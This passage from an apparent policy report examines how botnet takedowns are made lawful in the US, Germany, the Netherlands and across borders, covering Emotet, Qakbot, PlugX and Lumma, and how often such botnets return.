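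No-IP said that Microsoft had never asked it to block the names, although it had a team for handling abuse complaints. Microsoft blamed a technical error and returned the domains within days. The companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved with the malware, and Vitalwerks disabled the malicious names, which it could presumably have done in June if Microsoft had asked.

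The judge relied on Microsoft's account of how the filtering would work when making the order. The need for secrecy from the malware's operators justified not hearing them, but it was a poor reason not to hear Vitalwerks, an American business with a known address. Vitalwerks was the obvious party to tell the court how many lookups its customers made.

Neither Congress nor the courts changed the rules afterwards, and judges still grant Microsoft orders without hearing the other side. But Microsoft's main botnet cases since then have targeted domain names that criminals had registered or that their malware was going to generate, rather than an innocent provider's whole service. In 2020 it calculated more than six million names that the Necurs botnet would generate and had registries block them, much as police had done with Avalanche. In a case against Russian state hackers, a Virginia court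 appointed a retired judge to review the further names that Microsoft wanted to add. These practices make another case like No-IP less likely, but the law doesn't prevent one.

### The German order for Emotet

German prosecutors planning the Emotet takedown had no rule like 41(b)(6)(B), and they could not use a list of domain names because Emotet used none. Bertram calls their solution a "hybrid" order. It combined elements of a seizure with the use of technical means and extended in advance to systems that investigators had not yet found. The prosecutors added further seizure orders and relied on the doctrine of ancillary powers, under which an authority allowed to take a measure may also take the smaller steps needed to carry it out. Specialists from private companies took part as appointed experts in the proceedings, which gave their work a legal basis.

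Critics in Germany argued that the BKA had probably exceeded its powers and that the measures needed legal review, however successful the takedown had been. Their objection concerns the right to the confidentiality and integrity of one's own computer systems, which the Federal Constitutional Court recognized in 2008. Intruding on that right requires a clear statutory basis, and a combination of seizure rules and implied powers is a weak one.

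The authorities answered that they were gathering evidence. The BKA gave this as a reason for the three-month wait, and Bertram describes the police servers as infrastructure set up to preserve evidence. This is a fairly good defense of the redirection, which showed investigators which computers were infected. It is a much weaker defense of the shutdown on 25 April 2021, when the police file switched Emotet off, because that preserved no evidence. The shutdown averted a danger, which in Germany is mainly a job for the police of the 16 states. There doesn't seem to be a published court ruling on the point.

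The detectives' union, BDK (2026), later gave the critics some indirect support when it welcomed a new government draft for giving federal agencies their first explicit powers to stop cyberattacks preventively.

### The German law of 2026

The cabinet adopted that bill on 27 May 2026, according to the industry association Bitkom (2026), and sent it to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, on 22 June. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), printed as Drucksache 21/6585, would give the BKA the new task of acting against the danger of certain computer crimes, such as data theft, computer fraud and sabotage, in three cases. The first is a serious danger that Germany can only avert together with other states or international bodies, which fits a multinational takedown almost exactly. The other two are attacks on federal institutions and attacks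 that could affect Germany's defense or its standing abroad.

For this task the BKA receives three powers, and the Federal Police receives matching ones for its own duties:

- It may forbid anyone to operate a system from which the danger comes. Disobeying can cost up to 500,000 euros.
- It may restrict, block or redirect dangerous traffic and record it, without the knowledge of the people affected. It can order telecommunications and digital service providers to do the redirecting.
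- It may enter the system from which the danger comes, also secretly, and read, delete or alter data there. This covers only malware, attack tools, their control and log files, traces of the attack, and data that the attack itself targeted or stole.

Police using the third power must, where they can, use technical means to limit it to such data. At the end, they must undo their changes if this is possible and doesn't defeat the purpose. An uninstaller would presumably count as a change they need not undo.

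The bill requires a court order only when police enter a private system without the owner's consent in a way that lets them collect data. There must also be an urgent danger to the security of the state, to essential institutions, to people's lives or freedom, to property of major public importance, or to the computers of a large number of people. A BKA department head applies to the court and may give the order alone in an emergency, but it lapses unless the court confirms it within three days. The first two powers need no court order, and neither does entering a server that criminals have rented. Under the bill's wording, police might not need an order to use a file that only deletes malware and reports nothing back, even on a family's laptop, whereas an American agent would need a warrant.

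Where the court requirement does apply, it is poorly suited to botnets because the application must identify the connection or device that police want to enter. In the Emotet case, police would have had to log infected computers as they connected and then apply for court approval in batches, while the IP addresses of home connections changed. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) avoids this by letting a judge approve access to a whole class of computers at once.

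Police must notify the owners of systems they have entered, but the BKA can postpone notice while it would endanger the purpose of the operation. The BKA can also forbid a hosting company or internet provider from telling its customers about a measure, but needs a court's consent to extend the ban beyond 12 months. The list of people police must notify does not include those whose traffic they only redirect. A separate article requires digital service providers to pass on warnings from the BSI, the federal cybersecurity office, and these may reach some of the people whose traffic was redirected.

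The BSI gains powers that are useful for sinkholes. It can order registries and registrars to change a domain's name server entries, and an objection doesn't suspend the order. When it orders providers to redirect traffic, it can refer to a list of domains and IP addresses and update the list as the source of the trouble moves, without issuing a new order. This addresses the same problem that the hybrid order for Emotet had to solve. The BSI may also keep data from redirected traffic for 24 months instead of three, which is useful because victims of Avalanche stayed infected for a long time.

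### Passage and criticism

The Bundestag passed the law on 12 November 2026 with the votes of the governing parties, CDU/CSU and SPD. Reuters' *Bundestag beschließt Gesetz für aktive Abwehr von Cyberangriffen* (2026) reports that parliament extended the BKA's use of the new tools to physical dangers, for instance to cut the link to a drone's controls, and tightened the rules on proportionality and private systems. If it is unclear whether a system is private or commercial, police must treat it as private. This could matter a great deal in a botnet case, because an infected machine looks much the same from outside whoever owns it. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved the law on 20 November, as Deutschlandfunk's *Sicherheitsbehörden erhalten mehr Befugnisse bei Cyberabwehr* (2026) reported. The law takes effect the day after its official publication.

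All three opposition parties voted against the law, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundestag gibt Sicherheitsbehörden neue Cyberabwehr-Befugnisse*. Steffen Janich of the AfD wanted the BSI alone to have the powers, and thought it unreasonable for an agency to order companies to shut down their systems for long periods. The SPD's Daniel Baldy replied that the law doesn't provide for long shutdowns. Konstantin von Notz of the Greens criticized duplicate structures. Jan Krampe of the Left criticized the handling of security flaws, arguing that police who want to break into systems have a reason to keep flaws secret, and that criminals and foreign intelligence services can use the same flaws.

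The most fundamental objection is constitutional. *Stellungnahme von Dr. Sven Herpig*, written for the think tank interface about the ministry's earlier draft, notes that many in the long debate had thought the BKA could not avert cyberattacks without a constitutional amendment, because that task belongs to the states. After the 2025 election, the government lacked the two-thirds majority to pass one. In Herpig's view, it got around the problem by spreading powers across the BKA, the Federal Police, the BSI and the foreign intelligence service, with no binding procedure for deciding who acts.

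Interior minister Alexander Dobrindt maintained that no amendment was necessary. heise online's *Permission for Hackback* reports that he drew a comparison with an unattended suitcase, which police deal with before asking who owns it. The comparison supports acting quickly, but it doesn't settle which police may act, and that is what lawyers disagree about. The bill seems to address this by limiting the BKA to international or federal cases, such as dangers that several states must avert together or attacks on federal institutions, because the constitution gives the federal government a role in fighting international crime and in defense. The Federal Constitutional Court may have to decide whether that is enough.

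Herpig also asked for published statistics on how often police use the powers and for an independent check, for example by the data protection commissioner, since people who never learn of a measure can't challenge it. The bill's duty to notify owners meets part of this objection, but not for redirected traffic. He also questioned the draft's priorities, since its staffing would have let the BSI carry out only three searches a year for hidden intruders in other organizations' networks, while the police would have received about 300 posts for active defense by 2030.

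Only authorities can use the new powers. Boll, Gärtner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Maßnahmen aktiver Cyberabwehr* that private security researchers in Germany who redirect a botnet's traffic or remove malware from victims' machines often have to use the same techniques as the criminals, and so risk prosecution and claims for damages whatever their intentions. Microsoft avoids this risk in its American lawsuits because the court approves its plan in advance.

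### The Dutch hacking power

In October 2010, without a clear rule permitting it, Dutch police took over the servers of the Bredolab botnet and used the botnet itself to show a warning on infected computers. Lawyers questioned whether this was legal. The Computer Crime Act III, in force since 1 March 2019, settled the question by adding to the code of criminal procedure a power to enter computers secretly.

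The power is for criminal investigations, so it requires suspicion of a crime, whereas the German law requires a danger. The suspected crime must allow for pre-trial detention and seriously disrupt the legal order, and the investigation must urgently need the intrusion. A public prosecutor issues the order after an investigating judge authorizes it in writing. The order lasts up to four weeks, and the prosecutor can seek extensions of up to four weeks each.

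The law also limits what police may do once they are inside a computer. They may identify the computer or its user, or carry out a wiretap or surveillance through it. To copy stored data or make it inaccessible, they must suspect a more serious crime, one that carries at least eight years in prison or appears on a list set by government decree. The power to make data inaccessible matters for takedowns because it can include disabling malware. Whether that power extends to computers outside the Netherlands is a separate question.

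Two Dutch rules answer objections that German critics raised. Police who use a flaw unknown to the software's maker must report it to the maker, and may delay only with a judge's authorization. The justice inspectorate also checks how police use the power and publishes a yearly report. The person concerned must be told as soon as the investigation allows, unless this isn't reasonably possible, as will often be true for botnet victims whom police know only by an IP address.

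### The routes compared

The German row follows the bill as the government introduced it, with the parliamentary change on doubtful cases.

| Route | Who decides | Suspicion or danger required | May victims' computers be changed? | Who is told, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US warrant, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) | One federal judge | Probable cause; damaged computers in five or more districts | Yes, in practice, within the warrant's limits | The owner, through reasonable efforts; the judge can allow a delay |
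| US government injunction | A federal judge, who at first hears only the government | Fraud or illegal interception, under way or imminent | Only slightly so far, as with Coreflood's stop command | The defendants, after the first order; the statutes don't mention victims |
| Microsoft lawsuit | A federal judge, who at first hears only Microsoft | Harm to the company from probable violations of law | Not usually; Citadel was an exception | The defendants, by email and on a website, after the first order |
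| Germany, 2026 law | The BKA or Federal Police; a court if they can collect data from a private system | Danger of listed computer crimes; an urgent danger where a court decides | Yes, but only data connected with the attack | The owner of a system police entered, once this no longer endangers the operation |
| Netherlands, since 2019 | A prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorization | Suspicion of a serious crime; a graver one for copying or blocking data | Police may make data inaccessible | The person concerned, when the investigation allows and if reasonably possible |

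## How is a takedown made lawful in dozens of countries at once?

Under international law, a state may not carry out police work on another state's territory without that state's consent, so an American warrant or a Dutch hacking order gives police no power in any other country. The classic authority is the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that no state may use its powers on another's soil unless some rule allows it. According to *Transnational Government Hacking* (Daskal, 2020), a US judge cannot issue a warrant for a device known to be abroad, so agents must ask the government of the country where it is, even if that government is unlikely to help. Agents who access the device anyway may be committing a crime under that country's law.

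Usually each state acts at home, under its own orders, on an agreed day. The Emotet seizures of January 2021 worked this way, and nobody had to enforce a court order abroad.

The countries need to agree on a day to act because operators who lose servers in one country will quickly move the rest. The day also has to fall while every country's search warrants and hacking orders are valid, and these usually lapse within weeks.

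### Asking another state to act

The oldest route is mutual legal assistance, a formal procedure in which one state asks another to gather evidence or seize property for it. A prosecutor's request sets out the facts, the suspected crime and the measure wanted. It usually goes from one justice ministry to another, and the receiving state carries it out under its own law or refuses. In the GameOver Zeus case, the United States relied on assistance treaties with the United Kingdom and Luxembourg for coordinated seizures, according to Botconf's *How to dismantle a botnet* (2014).

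In 2014 the committee that oversees the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty found that countries typically took six to 24 months to answer each other's requests for legal assistance. Avalanche's operators changed servers every week or two, so an ordinary request would have reached the right country long after the server had gone.

Bertram lists the limits of each country's law among the main difficulties in the Emotet case, because a measure that a German court had ordered needed a legal equivalent in the Netherlands, Ukraine or Lithuania. The Frankfurt prosecutors dealt with this by writing their requests together with the people who would receive them. In the Netherlands, the new hacking law provided the legal equivalent.

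Since 2017, most EU members have used a faster tool among themselves, the European Investigation Order. A judge or prosecutor fills in a standard form, and the authority that receives it has 30 days to recognize it and normally another 90 to gather the evidence. That authority can refuse only on listed grounds, such as harm to national security. The order covers only evidence, so investigators can use it to get a copy of a server but need a separate freezing order to freeze a suspect's cryptocurrency in another member state. Denmark and Ireland don't take part, so the Danish authorities who joined the June 2026 round of Operation Endgame must have used other arrangements.

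The EU has also adopted rules, due to apply from 18 August 2026, that let judicial authorities send an order for data directly to a hosting company or other provider in another member state. The provider has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency.

Countries that investigate the same group for months can set up a joint investigation team by signing an agreement that fixes its purpose, members and end date. In a French-Dutch team, for example, the Dutch members can ask their own colleagues to carry out a search in the Netherlands as they would in a domestic case, then share the results with the French members without a formal request. The team has no powers of its own, and its members must follow the law of the country where they are working.

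### Who brings the countries together

Two EU agencies in The Hague, Eurojust and Europol, do most of the coordination, but neither can search a house or arrest anyone, because the EU treaties reserve coercive measures for national authorities. Each member state sends a representative to Eurojust, and several other countries, including the United States, post liaison prosecutors there. At Eurojust's coordination meetings, the prosecutors decide which country will seize which servers, which will prosecute each suspect, and when to act.

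Police and prosecutors from the countries involved in the Emotet takedown planned a common strategy at regular conferences held by Eurojust, which Europol also attended. The action day fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the partners ran command centers at both agencies with some staff on site and others on video. They also agreed on a handling code for the seized data, a label that sets conditions on what the recipient may do with it.

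The agencies divided the work in much the same way in June 2026. Eurojust brought the authorities together before the action week and kept a channel open during it for judicial follow-up. Europol passed information between police forces in real time and checked suspects, servers and payments against other cases. Having both channels helps when a server turns out to be in an unexpected country. Europol can alert the police there at once, but they may need a new court order before they can act.

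Europol also hosts the Joint Cybercrime Action Taskforce, which began work in September 2014. EU countries and outside partners, including the United States, post cybercrime officers to the taskforce in The Hague, where the officers propose cases to one another and decide which to pursue together. This saves time at the start of an investigation, when police in three countries may be watching parts of the same botnet without knowing about each other's work.

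When countries cooperate in this way, each benefits from the broadest powers any of them has. The Dutch police could reach Emotet's servers, which the FBI could not. A senior FBI official described this to CyberScoop as "working within the legal frameworks of each individual partner". Each step was probably lawful for the police who took it. But an operation planned around one country's permissive rules may affect the owner of an infected computer in a country with stricter rules on police hacking.

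### What the treaties provide

The main treaty is the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which took effect in 2004. It had 67 parties in October 2022 (Rosenberg 2023, *Seizing the Means of Disruption*), and more have joined since. Russia and China are not parties.

The Budapest Convention's most useful provisions for botnet cases deal with speed. One party can ask another to preserve data on a computer in its territory for at least 60 days, which leaves time for a formal request. Each party also runs a contact point that answers at any hour. The requesting state must still wait to see the preserved data, with one exception. If the records show that the traffic passed through a provider in another country, the requested state must quickly disclose enough to identify that provider. Investigators can therefore follow a chain of proxy servers such as Avalanche's without waiting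 months at each link.

Article 32 lets police access data in another party's territory without asking that party in two cases. They may read anything open to the public, and they may access stored data if a person with lawful authority to disclose it agrees, for example when a suspect shows them a mailbox stored abroad. The negotiators discussed wider powers at length but could not agree on any. The article covers only access to data, so it gives police no right to delete or replace a program on a computer abroad, even if the owner consents.

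A Second Additional Protocol to the convention opened for signature in May 2022. It would let investigators directly ask a foreign registrar who registered a domain name and order foreign providers to identify a customer. It also sets faster procedures for emergencies. Its negotiators considered cross-border searches but ran out of time. The protocol needs five ratifications to take effect, and by the start of 2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it.

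The UN General Assembly adopted a wider treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. More than 60 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not. It contains similar rules on urgent preservation and contact points, and could extend them to countries that have stayed out of the Budapest Convention. It has no counterpart to the Budapest Convention's Article 32, and its article on sovereignty bars states from using the treaty to perform police functions in another state's territory. Human rights groups object that governments could use it to demand evidence against journalists and critics. The treaty takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. The UN convention against organized crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years to reach that number.

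### Software that reaches victims everywhere

National authorities can seize a server on an agreed day because they know which country it is in. But a police uninstaller goes to every infected computer that contacts the police server, and those computers may be in more than a hundred countries.

The warrant in the Qakbot takedown applied only to computers in the United States, yet the U.S. Department of Justice's affidavit to the judge stated that victims' computers "throughout the world" would download the file. The published version of the affidavit cites no legal authority for the computers abroad. The US Constitution probably did not require one, because the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches does not extend to a foreigner's property in another country. But that doesn't make the operation lawful under other countries' laws or international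 law. The FBI had counted active Qakbot relays in 63 countries. Only six other countries joined the operation, so at least 56 of the 63 had no announced part in it, although some may have agreed privately.

The FBI's treatment of the relays is harder to defend than its use of the uninstaller, because an FBI computer contacted the relays, whereas the ordinary infected computers made contact themselves.

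Hasherezade and Segura quote an FBI agent who told the court in the Emotet case that "Foreign law enforcement agents, not FBI agents" had replaced the malware. The U.S. Department of Justice added that the servers were in those agents' own jurisdiction. On this account, the FBI had not touched a foreign server, and the Dutch had changed files only on machines in the Netherlands.

That covers placing the file, but not its arrival on computers in other countries. The United States had consented for American computers by taking part, and the FBI had also obtained warrants. Eight other governments took part or assisted. FBI representatives abroad contacted the authorities in more than 50 countries, but only to tell them about hacked addresses at their hosting companies. The department's announcement doesn't mention asking any of them for permission to change their residents' computers.

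### Does an uninstaller breach sovereignty?

Lawyers disagree, largely about what sovereignty forbids online. Most states that have taken a position, and most scholars, consider sovereignty a binding rule. The British government, as Boll and colleagues explain, treats it as a guiding principle that is not binding in itself, so that only the use of force or interference in a state's internal affairs breaks international law. Two American lawyers, Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, have also argued that sovereignty does not completely bar one state from affecting computers in another.

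Those who accept the rule disagree about what breaks it. The legal scholar Przemysław Roguski holds that any unauthorized intrusion into computers in another state is enough. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of legal experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations, requires physical damage, a loss of function, or the usurpation of powers that belong to the other state. In one of its examples, which is close to the Emotet case, police take over a botnet's control servers in another country to collect evidence without that country's consent. This breaches the country's sovereignty because investigating crime there is its own government's job.

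Usurpation under the manual's test also doesn't depend on damage, so the most common defense of uninstallers, that they do hardly anything, fails. The Emotet and Qakbot files disabled malware and left the owners' own files alone, so they caused no damage that anyone would complain about. Running them abroad was still police work in someone else's country, as it would be if a foreign police officer entered a house only to remove a bomb.

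Under the manual's test for where an action takes place, as Daskal describes it, police who reach into a personal computer abroad are generally acting abroad. The test depends on whether the data was meant to be accessible from the investigators' country, and data on a personal computer abroad generally isn't. A defender could argue that the police did not enter anything because the infected computers came to them, but that argument would also excuse a criminal who infects everyone who visits his website.

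Consent is a better defense. States that join an operation accept its effects on their territory, and the owners of infected computers would almost certainly agree if asked. Boll and colleagues think German criminal law would usually presume such consent when a researcher deletes malware from a victim's machine, because asking everyone first would take too long. That argument is stronger for Qakbot, where the whole operation depended on speed, than for Emotet, where the police waited three months before the shutdown. But an owner's consent covers only the owner's rights, so it cannot authorize foreign police to act in the country where the owner lives.

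Daskal proposes that governments seek another state's consent when they know a device is there and can reasonably ask. She makes exceptions where nobody can tell where the device is, or where asking would endanger the investigation or be impracticable. The FBI could not have claimed that it didn't know where the Qakbot victims were, since it had used their IP addresses to count the ones in the United States. It could have argued that telling dozens of governments in advance might alert the operators, who would then have changed their keys. This is a serious argument, and probably the real reason police do not ask. But Daskal considers only copying that leaves the data intact, and says that tools that delete or alter data raise further concerns.

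States may also respond to another state's unlawful act with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal. This doesn't help much against botnets, because most operators are private criminals and the countries where their victims live have done nothing that would justify a countermeasure.

The last defense is that no government seems to have protested publicly about the files police sent to computers infected with Emotet or Qakbot. Silence can help to create a new rule of customary law if states knew what had happened and the circumstances called for a reaction. Many did know, because the FBI announced the Qakbot operation and the Shadowserver Foundation then sent national response teams lists of infected addresses. Their silence therefore carries some weight, but it would carry more if they had something to lose by accepting these operations. A government that is glad to be rid of Qakbot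 may still object when a rival's police send files to its citizens' computers, and China, for example, takes a strict view of sovereignty.

Rosenberg, then a law student at New York University, sees the Emotet takedown as part of a trend in which states extend their police powers abroad because no treaty clearly stops them. His other example, the FBI's removal of web shells from Microsoft Exchange servers, is weaker evidence of this because the warrant covered servers in the United States. He also reads Article 22 of the Budapest Convention as a limit on enforcement, though it deals with which offenses a state must be able to prosecute. He is more convincing when he says that the convention leaves safeguards mostly to national law and creates no rights specifically for people affected by a foreign operation.

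He suggests three reforms: letting a state act when a crime has substantial effects on it, requiring it to use the least intrusive means, and creating a procedure for individual complaints. The first would do little to restrain states, since a large botnet has substantial effects almost everywhere. The second would be useful because police would have to explain why they could not simply sinkhole the traffic. In the Emotet case they had a good answer, since there were no domain names to redirect.

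The EU already has a rule for a similar problem. In 2020 French police, working in a joint team with the Dutch, sent software to phones on EncroChat, an encrypted network popular with criminals, and collected messages from users in 122 countries. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that this was interception, and that a member state must notify the member state where the target is. That state has 96 hours to object if its own law would not allow the measure in a similar case. The rule binds only EU members and does not cover an uninstaller that collects no communications, but it suggests that giving notice need not take months.

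### PlugX: letting each country decide

Hackers linked to China have used PlugX, a program that gives its user remote control of a computer, since at least 2008. In 2020 one group made a version that copied itself onto USB drives, so it could reach computers with no internet connection. It spread far beyond any likely target, and the group eventually stopped using the server that controlled it.

In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia rented that server's old IP address for $7. Infected computers were still contacting it, and within half an hour Sekoia was receiving about 1,000 requests a second. In their conference talk *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) reported that the company logged 2.5 million IP addresses in more than 170 countries over the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 active on a typical day.

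They also found that they could command the malware. It encrypted its traffic with a key in two parts. One was the same in every copy and the other came from the server, so whoever held the address had both. They worked out two ways to remove it:

- **Self-deletion.** PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. A single reply from the server triggered it, and the same reply worked on every computer. An infected USB drive stayed infected and could put the malware back.
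- **A cleaning program.** Six replies could install a small program that also cleaned any drive plugged in at the time. It was much more intrusive, because it moved folders and deleted files on people's drives.

Sekoia could therefore have sent a command to delete the malware to every infected computer that contacted its server. Its researchers worried about the law, The Record reported, and instead proposed what they called sovereign disinfection. Each country's police or response team would receive data on infections in its own networks and decide whether to act, according to Security Affairs' *French authorities launch disinfection operation to eradicate PlugX malware from infected hosts*.

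The company built a website for this in a week. An official logged in, looked at the infections in their country and chose which networks or addresses to clean. When a computer at one of those addresses next contacted the server, it received the deletion command, and the server recorded the event. Infected computers in countries that had not agreed went on contacting a harmless server.

The Paris public prosecutor's office opened the operation on 18 July 2024, and Europol offered the method to partner countries. About a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria had benefited within the first days, according to The Hacker News (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* gives the final response:

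| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Countries with infections | More than 170 |
| Countries that asked for data on their infections | 34 |
| Countries interested in disinfection | 22 |
| Countries that carried it out | 10 |
| IP addresses that received the command | 5,539 |

Fewer than 6% of the affected countries took part, and the command reached about one address for every 18 active on a typical day. Sekoia explained that the countries that signed up were not the most infected and that some had listed only particular networks or addresses. Sekoia sent 59,475 commands, nearly eleven for each address, probably because some addresses had many computers behind them and some computers had caught the malware again from a USB drive.

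The FBI used the same commands for computers in the United States, after tests confirmed that they did not affect legitimate software or collect content. The U.S. Department of Justice obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. The first was issued in August 2024 and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then, Sekoia had controlled the address for more than 15 months, and the clean-up had taken nearly six months. By comparison, the FBI began sending the Qakbot uninstaller four days after a judge signed the warrant.

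The low turnout is weaker evidence against asking governments first than it looks. The group behind PlugX had abandoned the server and Sekoia held the address, so a government that did nothing faced little immediate danger. More governments might have agreed to act against Qakbot, which could deliver ransomware within minutes. But asking was also easier with PlugX, because nobody had to keep the plan secret. If the FBI had explained its Qakbot plan to 63 governments in advance, the operators might have heard about it.

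Part of the PlugX method would still work in a secret operation. A police server can identify the country a computer is connecting from, so police could send the uninstaller only to computers in countries that have agreed, cut the others off from the criminals, and offer those countries' governments the uninstaller once the operation is public. This would have limited where the FBI sent the Qakbot uninstaller, but not where it changed the relays, because it had to take those over wherever they were before it could reach the other infected computers.

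## Do botnets come back after a takedown?

PlugX was easy to disrupt in one respect, because its operators had already abandoned it. Most operators try to recover what they lose. Emotet returned almost ten months after its takedown, Qakbot in less than four months, and Lumma Stealer, an infostealer (malware that copies passwords and other login data), within weeks. Emotet and Qakbot came back smaller, while Lumma regained most of its former activity.

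One takedown can have several results at once, and researchers measure each in a different way:

| Outcome | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The network stays dead | No working control servers and no new versions of the malware | Operators also take long breaks |
| The same group rebuilds | Shared code, payment addresses, court records | Somebody else may have bought or copied the code |
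| Rivals take its customers | Other malware grows as the first disappears, and total attacks hardly fall | Rivals may have been growing anyway |
| Infected machines stay infected | Computers that keep contacting a sinkhole | One computer can appear under several IP addresses |

Conficker's operators, for example, lost their botnet for good, yet nearly a million computers still had the worm six years later.

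### Emotet, Qakbot and Lumma

On the evening of 14 November 2021, computers infected with TrickBot began to download a new version of Emotet. TrickBot's operators had once paid Emotet's operators to spread TrickBot. In October 2020, Microsoft announced that it and its partners had disabled 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure in a takedown, but thirteen months later TrickBot still controlled enough computers to restart Emotet.

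The new Emotet used different encryption, so police could not replace it the way they had replaced the old one. By March 2022 Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected computers in 179 countries. The pre-takedown figure of 1.6 million covers a longer period, but the gap is so large that the new botnet was almost certainly smaller.

Emotet then operated in bursts. In 2022 Microsoft began to block macros by default in Office files from the internet, which closed off Emotet's usual way into a computer. The operators stopped sending spam in July 2022, resumed for about two weeks in November, and tried again in March 2023, hiding the malware in OneNote notebooks. Large campaigns seem to have ended that spring. The takedown stopped Emotet for almost ten months, and its operators lost most of their infected computers, but Microsoft's change probably contributed at least as much to the later decline.

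Qakbot's operators seem to have hardly paused after the takedown. In October 2023 Cisco's security researchers reported that people they linked to Qakbot, with moderate confidence, had been emailing ransomware since early August and had continued afterwards. The researchers suggested that the FBI had disabled the control servers but not the systems that sent the spam. On 11 December Microsoft detected Qakbot itself in a small email campaign that targeted the hospitality industry and impersonated the US tax authority. Qakbot doesn't seem to have come close to its former size since then.

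US prosecutors gave one explanation in an indictment unsealed on 22 May 2025. They allege that Rustam Gallyamov of Moscow led the group, and that he and his associates found other ways into companies' networks after the takedown. In "spam bomb" attacks, they flooded a company's employees with unwanted email, then tricked them into granting access to their computers, apparently by offering to fix the problem. Prosecutors say the group did this as recently as January 2025 and installed the ransomware Black Basta and Cactus on victims' systems. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the group's extortion continued for at least 16 months after the FBI destroyed the botnet.

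Within weeks of the Qakbot takedown, phishing emails much like Qakbot's were delivering two other loaders, DarkGate and then Pikabot. The email security company Cofense inferred that the people behind the Qakbot campaigns had switched malware. Police then had to act against Pikabot too, in May 2024.

Lumma recovered fastest. On 21 May 2025 Microsoft, the US Justice Department, Europol and a Japanese partner announced that they had seized or blocked about 2,300 of its domain names. Microsoft had counted 394,000 infected Windows computers in the two months before. Within days, a Lumma developer told customers that the service was working again. The developer said police had broken into the main server and wiped it, but could not seize it because of its location. By July the security company Trend Micro was seeing nearly as many targeted accounts as before the takedown.

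Lumma suffered another setback in the autumn, when someone published the personal details of people who allegedly ran it. The group also lost control of its Telegram accounts in September. Trend Micro then saw Lumma's activity drop as customers moved to two rival infostealers, Vidar and StealC (police struck StealC twice in 2026). Lumma's activity picked up again in late October. Exposing its alleged operators seems to have hurt Lumma more than losing 2,300 domain names did. However, Trend Micro sees only what its own products detect, and Lumma may still have been weak from the May operation.

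### Domain names that court orders missed

Some botnets recover quickly because the takedown left part of their infrastructure in place. Nadji and colleagues tested this in 2013 on three cases that Microsoft had brought to court. The cases concerned the spam botnet Kelihos, a botnet built with Zeus, and 3322.org, a Chinese domain whose subdomains served the Nitol botnet. The researchers used records of domain lookups by customers of a large North American internet provider:

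1. They started with the domain names that each court order listed.
2. They found the IP addresses behind those names in the week before the takedown, and then every other name that had pointed to the same addresses.
3. From this larger set they picked out the names that known malware contacted, and separately those that a scoring system rated as probably malicious.
4. They compared the daily lookups of each group with those of the names in the takedown.

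A ratio above 1 in the table suggests that the takedown missed names that infected computers were using.

| Takedown | Names that known malware contacted | Names rated probably malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Kelihos, 2011 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Zeus, 2012 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 3322.org, 2012 | 13.8 | 19.0 |

The 3322.org operation missed the most. The court had put Microsoft in charge of answering lookups for the whole domain. Microsoft sent the names it considered malicious to a sinkhole and answered lookups for the rest normally, so its reliable servers were now handling the malicious names it had missed. In the Zeus case, Microsoft sinkholed more names than the court order listed. Measured against all the names it sinkholed, the ratio for probably malicious names falls from 3.9 to 2.2.

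The accuracy of these ratios depends on the scoring system, because nobody had a complete list of each botnet's domains to check it against. The study also looked at only 14 days around each takedown, so it can show how thorough an operation was but not whether the botnet returned.

The researchers called the Kelihos takedown largely a success because lookups of the seized domain names stopped the same day, although the takedown left other, probably malicious names alone. But the malware could also pass orders directly between infected computers, and new variants appeared soon afterwards. The FBI had to act against Kelihos again in 2017.

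Nadji and colleagues also examined 45 botnets that were active in April 2013. They ran the malware, made its control servers appear to be offline, and watched how it responded. Two botnets fell back on a domain generation algorithm and one on peer-to-peer contact. Another 17 tried a fixed list of spare domains, and 25 had no fallback. The researchers concluded that defenders could probably disable 42 of the 45 through the domain name system alone. But they had picked botnets that a security company was already tracking by domain name, so the sample could not have included one like Emotet, which didn't use domain names. Disabling a botnet also doesn't stop its operator from building another.

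### What operators keep if police cannot arrest them

Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. A US indictment can keep a Russian operator from traveling to countries that would arrest him, but it doesn't shut down his business. After a takedown he still has the malware's source code, his customers, his knowledge of what went wrong and any money police did not find. He has lost servers, domain names and infected computers, but he can replace them by renting new servers and paying somebody to send more spam.

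Replacing seized servers and domain names costs little compared with what a large group earns. Emotet's operators spent only about 5% as much on infrastructure as passed through their accounts on one virtual currency platform. If that money was income, doubling the infrastructure cost would still have left the business very profitable. Infected computers are harder to replace, so the Emotet and Qakbot operations, which removed them from the operators' control, probably did more lasting damage than the Lumma operation, which mostly took domain names.

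In *Botnet Spotlight*, written for Spamhaus, Arnold (2026) compares two cases from the second half of 2025. Latrodectus, a loader that police had already acted against, resurfaced. For VenomRAT, which gives its user remote control of a computer, Arnold expects a lasting decline in control servers is likely because police arrested the alleged developer. Arnold made this forecast in January 2026, only a few months after the arrest, so it was too early to know whether the decline would last.

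Older cases mostly support the same view. Kelihos came back after 2011, but it doesn't seem to have returned since Spanish police arrested its alleged operator in April 2017. Avalanche hasn't returned as a platform, even though a Ukrainian court released one of its two suspected administrators soon after the raids. He stayed at large until February 2018. Conficker's authors abandoned their botnet even though no one had publicly identified them.

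This comparison has a flaw that more cases would not fix. Police arrest operators who live in or travel to cooperating countries. These operators may be less careful or less well protected than those who stay in Russia, so their botnets might have been easier to end even without an arrest. Still, unlike a server seizure, an arrest removes the person who knows how to rebuild the botnet.

### Infected computers outlast their operators

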